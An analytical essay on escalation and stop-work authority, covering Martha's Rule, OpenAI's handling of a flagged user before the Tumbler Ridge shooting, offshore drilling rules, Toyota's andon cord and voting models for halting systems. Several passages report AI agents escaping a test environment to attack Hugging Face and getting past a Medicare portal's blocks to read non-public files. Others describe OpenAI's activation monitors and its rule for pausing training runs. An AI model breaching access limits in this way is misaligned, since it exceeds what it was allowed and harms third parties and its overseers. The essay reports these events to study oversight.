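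The nurse could also have a direct line that reaches the director with probability 0.8, to use alongside the ordinary route. The probability that both managers forward the concern is 0.64, so the ordinary route fails with probability 0.36. The direct line fails with probability 0.2. If these failures are independent, both routes fail with probability 0.36 × 0.2 = 0.072, and her concern reaches the director with probability 0.928. The other three steps (noticing, raising and acting) together succeed with probability 0.512, so the whole process succeeds with probability 0.512 × 0.928, or about 0.48.

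This figure assumes that the managers and the line fail independently. A fault that is hard to explain may defeat both, which would lower the figure. The overall chance ranges from 0.41, if the line fails only when the managers fail too, to 0.51, if the two never fail together. The line can't raise it above 0.51 because it does nothing for the people who never notice or never speak.

The line might still help some of those people, because a nurse who would not tell her charge nurse may be willing to ring a separate team. If anyone who notices the fault has a 0.8 probability of reaching the director through the line, whether or not they would have told the charge nurse, the chance rises to 0.58.

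A line can also do harm at the last step, because the director now hears from everyone, including people with weak complaints, and has less time for each. If the extra calls lowered his chance of acting on a good reason from 0.8 to 0.55, the first version of the line would leave the hospital where it started, at 0.33. All these probabilities are invented, but the example suggests checking, before installing a line, whether its failures would have the same causes as those of the ordinary route and whether the person receiving the calls can handle them.

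### Martha's Rule

Martha's Rule gives people in England's hospitals a direct line of this kind. Patients and families who think that a ward isn't responding to a deterioration can ask for a rapid review by a different team, and staff can do the same at any time. The rule is named after Martha Mills, who died in 2021, aged 13, after she developed sepsis in hospital while being treated for a pancreatic injury. Staff did not respond to her parents' concerns that she was getting worse. A coroner found in 2022 that she would probably have survived if the hospital had moved her to intensive care earlier.

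Hospitals received 19,177 Martha’s Rule calls between September 2024 and July 2026, including a record 1,678 in July, according to NHS England's *NHS to expand ‘life-saving’ Martha’s Rule to all A&Es* (2026). The line then covered 221 hospital sites, and hospitals are due to extend it to emergency departments by March 2028. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) covers the outcomes of the first 13,481 calls, up to March 2026.

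| Calls to March 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All calls | 13,481 |
| Calls about acute deterioration | 4,336 |
| … leading to a transfer, such as to intensive care or a specialist ward | 574 |
| … leading to another change in treatment | 1,930 |
| … leading to documented advice only | 1,832 |

About one call in five led to a transfer or another change in treatment for a deteriorating patient. The others were not all false alarms. About 3,340 raised a different clinical concern, such as delayed medication, and almost as many turned out to be about communication.

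Staff made 1,937 of the calls, and 60% of these were about acute deterioration, against 29% of families' calls and 20% of patients'. Staff already have ordinary ways to get help for a patient, so each of their calls probably means that those had failed or seemed likely to. *More than 500 lives may have been saved by Martha's Rule* (Luck, 2026) quotes Martha's parents, who blame "hierarchy, poor communication and some doctors' resistance to being challenged". In March 2026 staff made 156 calls across 216 reporting sites, an average of less than one per site. This could mean that the ordinary routes mostly work, or that staff don't know about the line or feel that using it would accuse a colleague.

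The most useful figures for anyone who runs an automated alert are those on early-warning scores. From June 2025 to March 2026, staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about deterioration. In 1,816 of these cases (81%) the score would not have triggered an escalation, yet 1,248 of those patients then had a transfer or another change in treatment. The score had missed something that people saw, which is the opposite fault from that of the invented hospital's alert. The calls over-represent the score's failures, because when the score does trigger, a team usually comes and nobody needs to ring the line. The 81% is therefore not the share of deteriorating patients that the score misses. NHS England warns against using the data to compare ways of escalating.

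The data also can't show how many of the treatment changes would have happened anyway, a few hours later. Finding out would require comparing similar wards with and without the line. The National Institute for Health and Care Research is funding a larger evaluation, and an interim one has looked at three hospitals that adopted the rule early. According to NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026), the interim evaluation found that patients, families and staff felt the rule amplified their voices, and that hospitals need to tell patients more clearly what they did after a call. Callers who hear nothing back may conclude that calling was useless and not call next time.

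A call under Martha's Rule changes one patient's care but not the score, so someone will also have to call for the next patient with the same unusual signs. The 1,816 cases are the start of a list of what the score misses, but they will improve it only if someone with the power to change the score reviews them.

### When the concern arrives and the answer is no

At OpenAI, some employees' concern about a user reached the company's leaders but changed too little. OpenAI's automated abuse detection flagged a ChatGPT account in June 2025 for conversations describing gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed them, and some recommended telling the Canadian police, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). Leaders decided the case fell short of the company's "higher threshold", which required a credible and imminent threat. OpenAI banned the account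 and did not contact the police. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooting.

On 10 February 2026 the user, then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, and then killed five children and an education assistant at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured.

Several parts of the story are disputed, including who made the decision. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that a dozen staff debated the matter and decided not to alert police. The Next Web says leaders overruled the employees who wanted to. Teachers, pupils and a principal who sued in September 2026 also say that leaders vetoed the safety team's recommendation, and they claim that Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs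 officer, was responsible for the decision (*OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, The Straits Times, 2026). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to him.

Outsiders also cannot easily judge how alarming the chats were. OpenAI gave them to the police after the shooting, but British Columbia's attorney general said that the company had refused to show them to the province, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. The province claims in its lawsuit that one telephone call could have prevented the killings. Nobody can know this, because it depends on what the police would have done with a call eight months before the attack. OpenAI has said that respect for the user's privacy supported its decision. Although the company's privacy policy at the time did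 not require a report, the province answers that it allowed the company to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April 2026 for not alerting the police. In a separate letter to Canadian ministers, the company said it had lowered its threshold for considering a referral, so a user no longer has to discuss "the target, means, and timing" of planned violence. It had also brought in mental health and behavioural experts to help assess cases, and set up a direct contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. OpenAI said it would refer the same conversations to the police under the new policy. The Next Web points out that the changes are voluntary and that leaders can still override a recommendation.

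The old threshold had some merit. Many people who write about violence will never commit any, and sending the police to their homes does real harm. A fixed standard also keeps one employee's alarm from deciding what happens to a user. Knowing how the case ended makes the danger look more obvious than it may have been in June 2025. But if a case had to contain a target, a means and a time, a reviewer with strong grounds for another kind of worry could not change the decision. Leaders could have weighed the reviewers' reasons against the company's and still said no, but such a checklist excludes the reviewers' reasons in advance.

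The employees who disagreed with the leaders seem to have had no further step to take inside the company. On most accounts their concern had already reached the leaders, so a better escalation path would not have helped. By the calculation above, a direct line raises only the chance that a reason reaches whoever decides.

### A default to stop

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month OpenAI described a new procedure in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token (roughly, a piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which look at the model's actions and reasoning. When the system finds a likely violation of a critical security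 boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are "expected to pause the activity".

The default matters most when nobody is sure whether a training run should stop. Suppose an alert takes six hours to investigate. If the default is to continue, the run goes on for all six hours, and the person who wants to stop it has to find the evidence and persuade the others. Anyone who wants to continue need only keep asking for more proof while the training goes on. If the default is to stop after half an hour, the run is paused for the remaining five and a half. The people who want it to continue then have to do the persuading, and any delay holds up their work. They are often the people who know the run best, so this rule gives the investigation to those who can do it fastest.

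Defaulting to a stop interrupts work needlessly whenever an alert is false, so it makes sense only where a real breach would do much more harm than a pause. If an hour of a real breach does 99 times as much damage as an hour's pause, pausing is the better choice once the chance that the alert is real exceeds 1%. If they do equal damage, the chance has to exceed 50%. OpenAI applies its rule only to its highest-priority alerts, where such a large difference in damage is more plausible. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers.

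OpenAI's announcement leaves the pause to the teams, one of which does the research that the pause would interrupt. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes the pause as automatic and likens it to a tool at the AI company Anthropic. That tool does act automatically, blocking a suspicious action, ending the task and alerting a human before the model can go further. OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up the activity. Since the teams then have 30 minutes to clear the alert, a run could continue for an hour before anyone pauses it. The announcement gives no count of alerts or pauses, so outsiders can't tell how often the teams clear an alert just before the deadline.

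Under OpenAI's new rule, an engineer's concern does not by itself trigger the deadline. The engineers who saw unauthorised agent traffic in May 2026 had no alert to support their concern, and under the rule they would still have to persuade somebody unless the monitoring had also flagged the traffic. OpenAI could extend the rule so that a member's written concern also pages the same three teams, with the same deadline. It would then need a way to handle mistaken and malicious concerns, as the NHS does when it sends a clinical team to find out what a call is about.

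### The notice to Australia

OpenAI was slower to tell an outside organisation about a problem than its own rule on training runs would suggest. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got around the blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It read files that were not public and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records. The later dates come mainly from government documents set out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

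| Period in 2026 | Length | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | up to 54 days | OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knew, but had not told the agency |
| 10 to 11 September | about 36 hours | OpenAI's email sat unread in an inbox for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 to 15 September | 4 days | The agency, Services Australia, confirmed the fault and took the portal offline |

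The offices of the prime minister and several other ministers heard about the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email. The agency had rated the incident low-impact, and the deputy prime minister later called its effects relatively minor, so the delay probably did little damage this time.

The first delay happened because OpenAI didn't notice the breach, which it found only by going back through billions of agent runs. The second is harder to excuse. OpenAI attributed it to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI had some reason to check first, since the minister responsible for the agency said the inbox was prone to hoaxes, and people eventually ignore a company that sends unverified warnings. But Services Australia could have taken its portal offline during the checks if it had known about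 the suspected breach. When OpenAI announced its 30-minute rule on 18 August, during those 29 days, it had made doubt about an alert a reason to pause, but it was still waiting to confirm the breach before telling the agency.

Kwon apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him saying "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and reports that OpenAI will now notify affected parties immediately. OpenAI will also need a better address for these notices. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the email of 10 September went to an address the agency checked once a day.

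## Stop-work authority: letting anyone halt the operation

Stop-work authority lets one person halt an operation on their own judgement and discuss the reasons afterwards. By contrast, an OpenAI engineer who is worried about a training run but has no alert to point to must persuade somebody before the run stops. Many companies in dangerous industries have written policies that give workers a version of the right sailors have on an aircraft carrier's deck.

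A stop-work rule has to specify who may call a halt, what exactly stops, who investigates, who may restart the work and what happens to the person who called the halt.

### One stop, from the call to the restart

The rules for oil and gas platforms in US waters answer most of these questions. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which oversees offshore drilling, added stop-work authority to them in April 2013 with *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013). Operators must include it in their safety programmes, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

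Suppose a cook on a platform sees a crane lifting a heavy pump above two mechanics, and the sling is visibly frayed. The stop-work rule, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?*, covers "all personnel", so the cook can stop the lift even though it isn't part of their job. There must be an imminent risk or danger, meaning one that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. The cook only needs to have reasonably thought that the sling might break, even if it would have held.

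Only the dangerous work has to stop, so drilling elsewhere on the platform can continue. The person in charge of the lift must stop it in an orderly and safe way, which here probably means lowering the pump onto a clear part of the deck instead of leaving it in the air. Everyone told to stop must do so immediately.

Once work has stopped, someone has to find out what was wrong. In Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority*, the safety manager Eric Bertolet warns employers against simply replacing the worker who stopped with one who is willing to carry on. Eddie Greer, of an organisation that certifies safety professionals, says the employer should tell the person who called the stop what the investigation concluded and what will change.

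Anyone can stop work, but only one person can allow it to resume. OSHAcademy's *Ultimate Work Authority Requirements* describes how an operator designates someone on the facility who has the final say on stopping work. According to OSHAcademy, work may resume when that person determines that the danger does not exist or no longer exists, and the decision should be put in writing as soon as practicable. If anyone could restart a lift, a supervisor annoyed by the halt could undo it within seconds. A named person who has to sign a record will probably be more careful, although that person may also be under pressure to keep the platform on schedule. The operator would also benefit from recording why the halt was called, because a crew that replaces one sling without noting the reason may never find out that the whole batch is wearing through.

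The rule also gives callers the right to act "without fear of reprisal", which is more protection than most American workers have. Federal law protects people who refuse dangerous work themselves, but Safety+Health explains that they do not get the same protection when they stop other people's work, as the cook did.

Workers can still be afraid to stop work despite a written promise of protection. The RAD Group, a safety consultancy, polled 2,600 workers in 14 countries and many industries. Nearly all of them had a stop-work policy at their workplace, yet more than 60% said they would not speak up or intervene if they saw something unsafe. Michael Allen of the RAD Group put this down partly to fear of retribution or of being ostracised. Some workers also knew that if their own department slowed down, another would have to speed up. The firm has a commercial interest in finding a problem,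 and it asked people to predict their own behaviour, but the share who expected to stay silent is still large.

### What happened on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven people died, and the well leaked oil for almost three months. The federal rule came three years later, but company policy already gave the crew stop-work authority. The joint investigation by the US Coast Guard and the offshore regulator concluded in 2011 that the crew's failure to stop work after several warnings had contributed to the blowout.

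The clearest warning came that evening. The crew lowered the pressure inside the well to test whether the cement at the bottom would keep oil and gas out. Each time they bled off the pressure in the drill pipe, it built up again, which meant that something was leaking in. After discussing this for some time, the crew and BP's representatives on the rig accepted that heavy fluid pressing down on a seal was causing the reading. They saw no flow from a second pipe and declared the test a success. The presidential commission on the disaster rejected their explanation in its report, *Deep Water* (2011).

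Anyone in that discussion could have halted the job, but by the end of it the people in charge seem to have believed there was no reason to. In terms of the five stages, they failed to notice the hazard, and people won't use a right to stop work if they don't think there is a hazard.

Some may have had doubts and kept them to themselves. A few weeks earlier Transocean, which owned the rig, had commissioned a survey of safety on several of its rigs, including this one. According to the commission, 46% of the crew members surveyed felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. They were describing their colleagues as well as themselves, so the figure doesn't measure how many were personally afraid. The reviewers found the Deepwater Horizon relatively strong in many aspects of safety management, but they also warned that crews might wrongly believe they knew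 all the hazards. That mistaken belief fits what happened with the pressure test better than fear does, though both could have been present.

The 2013 rule deals mainly with fear and with who makes the final decision. A default like OpenAI's 30-minute rule might do more to help a crew that has convinced itself of a wrong reading. An unexplained test result would stop the job until someone had explained it to people who were not in the room.

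### Toyota's cord

A worker on a Toyota assembly line needs much less conviction to act. Anyone who has a problem pulls a cord that runs along the line, called the andon cord after a Japanese word for a lamp. According to Toyota UK, a signboard then lights up with the number of the workstation, and a team leader goes there to help. Gardner Business Media's *Toyota Swaps Factory “Andon Cord” for Wireless Buttons* reports that the company has replaced the cords with wireless buttons at some plants.

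Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026), which draws on a handbook by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier, explains that after a worker pulls the cord, the line keeps moving to the next fixed position, the point at which every worker finishes one cycle of tasks. This usually leaves 5 to 30 seconds. If the team leader and the worker correct the problem and pull the cord again in that time, the line never stops. If they don't, it stops at the fixed position. Even then only one segment of the line halts at first, not the whole factory as many people believe. Small stocks of part-built cars between segments, about ten minutes' worth in total, let the other segments continue for a while.

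According to Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), Toyota chose a fixed position to give the supervisor time to solve the problem, and to keep the workstations in step if the line did stop. Workers interrupted halfway through a task are also more likely to make mistakes, so an instant halt could add new defects to the one just found.

Miller's *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?* cites the virtual tour of Toyota's Kentucky plant, which gave a figure of about 5,000 pulls a day when the plant was building 2,000 vehicles a day, or 2.5 pulls per vehicle. The figure includes pulls by workers who had run short of a part or couldn't keep up, and Miller does not report how many pulls stopped the line.

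Bertolet, the safety manager, thinks frequent use of stop-work authority is a sign of a larger problem, but he is talking about shutting down a job. Most of the 5,000 pulls a day at Toyota take only a few seconds of a team leader's time. Because the first step is so quick, workers can use it for small things, and they have had plenty of practice by the time something serious happens. Taiichi Ohno, who developed much of Toyota's system, is supposed to have said that a line that never stopped was either extremely good or extremely bad.

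### Why copies of the cord failed

Workers don't automatically pull the cord, even at Toyota. Fujio Cho, who ran the Kentucky plant in its early years, was surprised that workers there were afraid to pull it, according to Lean Blog's *How Toyota Leaders React to Mistakes* (2024).

By Liker's account, Ford made a serious attempt to use the cord at its truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan. It worked with former Toyota people for a couple of years and created a team leader role so that someone would be free to answer each pull. Ford's finance department then told the plant that it would be compared with a sister plant without team leaders, and that the role might be cut if it didn't turn out to be worthwhile. Liker thinks the old culture prevailed. He believes the approach would have worked with more time and better conditions, but admits that he can't prove it.

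In a comparison of labour costs, a team leader who waits for calls looks idle, and the defects she prevents do not appear. An organisation can therefore cut the team leaders who respond to the cord without anyone deciding to remove the cord itself.

Lean Blog's *Did Ford's Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (2026) reports that former Ford people mostly believe the culture improved under Alan Mulally, chief executive from 2006 to 2014, but that much of the improvement has since been lost. Its author, Mark Graban, points out that almost all of them left between 2003 and 2008, so they know about the later years only secondhand.

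General Motors had a similar disappointment when it tried to copy Toyota's whole system, which it had seen working at NUMMI, a plant the two companies ran together in Fremont, California. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *RIP NUMMI & Elevator Pitches*, Liker recalls a GM manager whom a vice-president ordered to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make his own plant look the same, which the manager knew at once was crazy. When GM took the system to its plant in Van Nuys, the workers were sceptical from the start. A transcript on Lean Blog (2015) suggests that one reason was that they didn't believe GM's threat to close their plant, whereas GM had already closed Fremont once before reopening it with Toyota. These accounts concern much more than the cord, so they are only indirect evidence about stopping the line.

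Liker and Meier advise against installing a stop cord before there are people to respond when someone pulls it. Graban has seen a hospital whose "stop the line" scheme for patient safety sent calls to an email inbox or to a telephone that sometimes switched to voicemail. A nurse who called and got no immediate answer would have had little reason to call again.

### Stopping work or changing how it is done

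In *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) studied how people decide to stop work in the liquefied petroleum gas industry, where many companies explicitly authorise everyone to stop unsafe tasks. They held ten focus groups with workers in various roles, asking what helped people to stop, what made it hard and what forms stopping took. They concluded that stopping depends on circumstances such as procedures, the people around and technical aspects of the job, as well as on the individual's willingness.

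Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) report in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* that workers in focus groups held back from stopping work because they feared how others would respond, disagreed about the risk or doubted that anyone would find them credible. Experience and job security also made a difference. A written policy helped because workers could cite it as their reason for stopping. General support from managers and the team also helped.

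Havinga and colleagues wanted to see ordinary stops as they happened, because people in focus groups talk about the stops they remember, which are likely to be the difficult ones. The lead researcher spent three months inside a water company. This study draws mostly on his shifts with six crews (ten operators) who repaired leaks and burst pipes. Some operators worked alone from a truck, and others worked in pairs with an excavator. He watched, asked questions between jobs and later interviewed supervisors and others. The researchers counted a stop-work decision whenever a crew considered not finishing a job at the assigned time with the usual crew, or decided not to.

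By this definition, stopping was routine. Operators who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half of the jobs observed, and more than half of the days included at least one stopped job. A crew would ring the dispatchers, explain what the job needed and move on. Crews did this because the job needed other equipment or more people, would outlast the shift, or would cut off many customers' water around dinner time. They didn't have to convince anyone, and nobody thought less of them for it. They didn't regard these as safety decisions, although better-equipped people often did the work as a result.

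The formal safety procedures had much less effect. Before each hazardous task, operators went through a checklist that implied they should stop if they could not meet every item. All but one of the crews said that some items on the lists they filled in that day were impossible. Some crews ticked these items, some left them blank and some marked them with a cross, but they all then did the work in much the same way. They saw no point in stopping, because the next crew would have the same tools and the same impossible item.

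The researcher saw only one stop that matched a checklist requirement. An operator found that his job was inside a railway corridor and phoned to say it needed a rail observer. He knew the requirement without opening the checklist, and the company could meet it by arranging for an observer. Havinga and colleagues conclude that people stop more readily when there is a better way to finish the job, and that organisations should provide such alternatives instead of relying on assertiveness training and stop-work policies.

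This finding is useful, but it comes from a small sample and may not apply to the halts that matter most. Handing a leaking water meter to another crew is very different from telling a rig manager to stop drilling. When a job in the study was urgent and no replacement crew was available, the crew consulted the dispatchers and carried on. Operators also felt more pressure to finish when customers had no water or when leaving would mean an open hole in the ground. Workers might still need a policy they can cite in these conditions, where stopping has consequences. The two studies are easier to reconcile if the first describes contested stops and the second describes uncontested ones.

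The ease of stopping work at the water company also had a drawback. Because crews rarely had to explain themselves, they told the dispatchers what the next crew would need but seldom discussed the underlying problem, so the impossible items stayed on the checklists. Each stop changed one job but not the procedure, much as a nurse's override changes one patient's treatment.

Havinga and colleagues also point out that companies often ask workers to sign a pledge to stop unsafe work. This turns a right into a duty, and after an accident an employer can hold the workers responsible for not having stopped. Bertolet similarly argues in Safety+Health that stop-work authority can shift responsibility onto employees when the employer shouldn't have given them unsafe work in the first place.

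### When the thing to halt is automated

Amazon gave its customer-service staff a version of the cord, according to Colin Bryar and Bill Carr, two former executives, in *Working Backwards* (2021). Jeff Bezos, the company's founder, had sat with an agent who knew that the item a customer was calling about often arrived damaged, but who had no way to stop the automated website from selling it. Amazon then gave agents a button that immediately removed a product's purchase options from the page until someone had dealt with the problem. Because the story is the recollection of two insiders, it is good evidence that the button existed but weak evidence of how often agents used it.

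Some companies that run self-driving vehicles go further and say that any employee can take the whole fleet off the road, though descriptions of the policy vary. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, described its policy in its chief executive's post *Putting Safety into Practice* (Urmson, 2019), in *Safety at Scale* (Aurora, 2022), and in its head of safety's interview with Tech Brew (2024). The robotaxi company Motional calls its policy the Red Button and describes it in a post (Motional, 2021) and in its *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment 2026* (Motional, 2026).

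| Company and year | What an employee can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora, 2019 | Ground the fleet, erring on the side of caution | Not described |
| Aurora, 2022 | "Request" a halt | Not described |
| Aurora, 2024 | Ground a fleet, "no questions asked" | The company reviews the decision |
| Motional, 2021 | File a Red Button ticket | Vehicles keep running while a triage team makes a recommendation and the region's executive decides |
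| Motional, 2026 | File a report suggesting a stop | A review, which may lead to grounding |

Motional's ticket is an escalation path. It may be fast, and the company promises confidentiality and no punishment for using it, but the fleet keeps running until an executive decides to stop it. Each vehicle also has a physical red button that stops only that vehicle. Aurora's policy is stop-work authority under its 2019 and 2024 wording. The 2022 wording could describe either stop-work authority or escalation, because it refers to a request, which someone could refuse. With stop-work authority, an analyst who spots a fault at 11 p.m. and can't reach a manager could still halt the operation.

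Urmson wrote that Aurora's employees feel comfortable using the policy, but he described no case of an employee grounding the fleet, and the posts of 2021 and 2022 contain none either. If the policy has never been used, that could mean, as with the few staff calls under Martha's Rule, that little goes wrong, or that nobody wants to be the one who took every truck off the road.

In the recorded halts of whole fleets, the company made the decision. In May 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo suspended service in five cities because of flood risk (Lu, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*). Quartz (2026) describes how an empty Waymo vehicle in Atlanta drove into a flooded road during heavy rain and stopped there for about an hour until the company recovered it. Waymo, which uses National Weather Service warnings among other signals to prepare its fleet, said the roads were flooding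 before any warning had been issued. Someone on that street could have seen the water before then. The reports don't make clear whether the suspension began with an employee's concern or with management, so the case shows that a company can halt its fleet quickly, but not whether its staff can.

The Atlanta vehicle also shows why "stop" needs a definition. A truck that brakes to a standstill on a motorway can cause the accident the halt was meant to prevent, so a fleet needs an equivalent of Toyota's fixed position, such as finishing the trip or pulling into a depot. It also needs an equivalent of the Toyota line's segments, so that a halt can be limited to part of the fleet. Motional can ground individual vehicles, part of the fleet or a wider set of operations, depending on the concern. Its conditions for restarting are stricter than the offshore rule's, at least on paper. Someone must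 evaluate the underlying issue, the company must put suitable mitigations in place, and its governance process must authorise the return to service.

Deciding when to restart is harder when software is at fault. The platform's manager can look at the new sling, but a vehicle that drove into a flooded road may seem to work normally on the next dry day. The person who authorises the restart needs evidence that the software now behaves differently in the conditions that caused the halt.

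The water company's crews could stop because another crew with other tools could take over. Vehicles that run the same software also lack that backup, because they are all likely to share the same fault. Changing nurses wouldn't help at the invented hospital either, because its alert treats dialysis patients the same way whoever is on duty. A nurse who could switch it off for the kidney ward would want to know that someone would still check those patients by hand, and she would probably hesitate if nobody had been given the time to do it.

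## How many people should be able to stop a system

On an oil platform, the cook alone can stop a crane. An organisation could instead require two people to agree before anything stops, which would prevent some needless halts but let some real hazards through. A small model quantifies this trade-off.

### One caller or two

Suppose n people watch an automated system during a shift, and each decides independently whether to call a stop. Each person calls a stop with probability d if there is a real hazard and with probability f if there is not. When one call is enough to stop the system, it keeps running through a hazard only if nobody calls a stop, which has probability (1 − d)ⁿ. The rule therefore catches a hazard with probability 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ and causes a false stop on a safe shift with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

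Under the one-caller rule, any one person can stop the system. If ten people each independently have a 0.2 probability of noticing a hazard and a 0.01 probability of calling a false stop on a safe shift, the group catches 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, of hazards. It also calls a false stop on 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, of safe shifts.

If the rule requires two callers, one call no longer stops the system. Exactly one person calls in 27% of shifts with a hazard (10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹) and in 9.1% of safe shifts (10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹). Subtracting these from the rates under a one-caller rule leaves 62% of hazards caught and false stops in 0.43% of safe shifts. The table is for a hazard rate of one shift per thousand.

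| Callers needed | Hazards caught | Safe shifts with a false stop | Stops that are real | Best rule if a missed hazard costs as much as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 9.6% | 1 in 108 | 340 to 8,400 false stops |
| 2 | 62% | 0.43% | 1 in 8 | 14 to 340 false stops |
| 3 | 32% | 0.011% | 3 in 4 | up to 14 false stops |

Letting one person stop the system, instead of requiring two, catches another 0.27 hazards per thousand shifts and adds about 91 false stops. The one-person rule is therefore better only if a missed hazard is more than about 340 times as bad as a false stop (91 divided by 0.27). If it is more than 8,400 times as bad, it would be better not to run the system at all, because the risk is too high even when none of the ten people calls a stop.

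A blowout on a rig is far worse than 340 short pauses, but a wrongly sorted invoice is not. Many cases are less obvious, partly because few organisations know their values of d and f. The threshold also depends on how common hazards are, and would be about 34 if they occurred in one shift in a hundred.

### Split decisions

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) studies the same trade-off for organisations that choose investment projects. It compares a polyarchy, in which either of two people can accept a project alone, with a hierarchy, in which both must approve it. The outcomes differ only when the two people disagree, so polyarchy is better if projects with one yes and one no are worth accepting on average. The figure of 340 comes from the same reasoning, applied to shifts with exactly one caller.

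Between these extremes are committees in which at least k of n members must agree. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, gives an exact formula for the best k and a simple interpretation of it: the smallest number of yes votes that makes accepting worthwhile. For stops, let h be the probability of a hazard on a shift and L the cost of missing one, measured in false stops. The best k is the smallest for which

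L × h/(1 − h) × (d/f)ᵏ × ((1 − d)/(1 − f))ⁿ⁻ᵏ > 1.

In the example, each extra caller multiplies the odds of a real hazard by about 25. If only one of the ten calls, the odds are 340 to 1 against a hazard. If two call, the odds are 14 to 1 against, and if three call, they are nearly 2 to 1 in favour.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988) show in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* that a larger committee should require more votes, although the requirement should grow more slowly than the committee. Suppose missing a hazard is as bad as 500 false stops. With ten watchers, one caller should be enough to stop the system, but with thirty, the best rule requires three. That rule catches 96% of hazards and causes a false stop in 0.33% of safe shifts, which is better on both counts than requiring two callers out of ten. An organisation can therefore let many people raise the alarm without causing too many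 false stops if it raises the number of callers needed for a full stop, though this takes up the attention of thirty people instead of ten.

In an earlier version of their work, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), Sah and Stiglitz wrote that the conditions favouring pure polyarchy over hierarchy "appear to be more plausible". *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, however, finds that using either form usually involves some inefficiency.

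Engineers face the same choice when they decide how many sensors must agree before a system shuts down automatically. *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (2020) distinguishes a dangerous failure, which prevents the system from responding to a real hazard, from a spurious trip, which shuts the plant down without one. According to Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS*, requiring two sensors out of two to agree reduces spurious trips but makes a failure to respond twice as likely as with one sensor. A common compromise is two out of three, which *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* describes as tolerating both kinds of failure. The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, for a nuclear plant, includes two-out-of-four voting in the shutdown logic.

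Two-out-of-three voting suits sensors because a good sensor rarely misses what it measures. If three sensors each independently miss a hazard 1% of the time, the vote misses it only 0.03% of the time. Three people who each independently notice a hazard with probability 0.2 would catch 10% of hazards under the same rule, half as many as one of them would catch alone. It would therefore be a mistake to use this rule for people wherever most people miss most hazards.

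### The unilateralist's curse

When any one person can act for everybody, a single misjudgement can harm the whole group, even if everybody means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which each member can take some step that affects all the others, such as publishing dangerous research. Each member estimates the value of the step with some error, and the step goes ahead if the most optimistic member thinks it worthwhile. If each of N people independently has probability p of mistaking a harmful step for a good one, the probability that somebody takes it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the same formula as for false stops.

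In the paper's example, a step's true value is −1, and the errors in people's estimates of it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person alone would take the step 16% of the time, but with four people there is about a 50% chance that at least one would. The paper recommends that people become more cautious as the group grows. If the values of possible steps vary around zero as much as the errors do, one person should act on any positive estimate, but each of four should act only on an estimate above 1. Discussion or a majority vote would also help.

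The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when each person can block something. Bostrom and colleagues give an example from Norse myth, in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses and he stays there. Someone about to use a veto should therefore consider that there may be nothing wrong, which would explain why nobody else objects.

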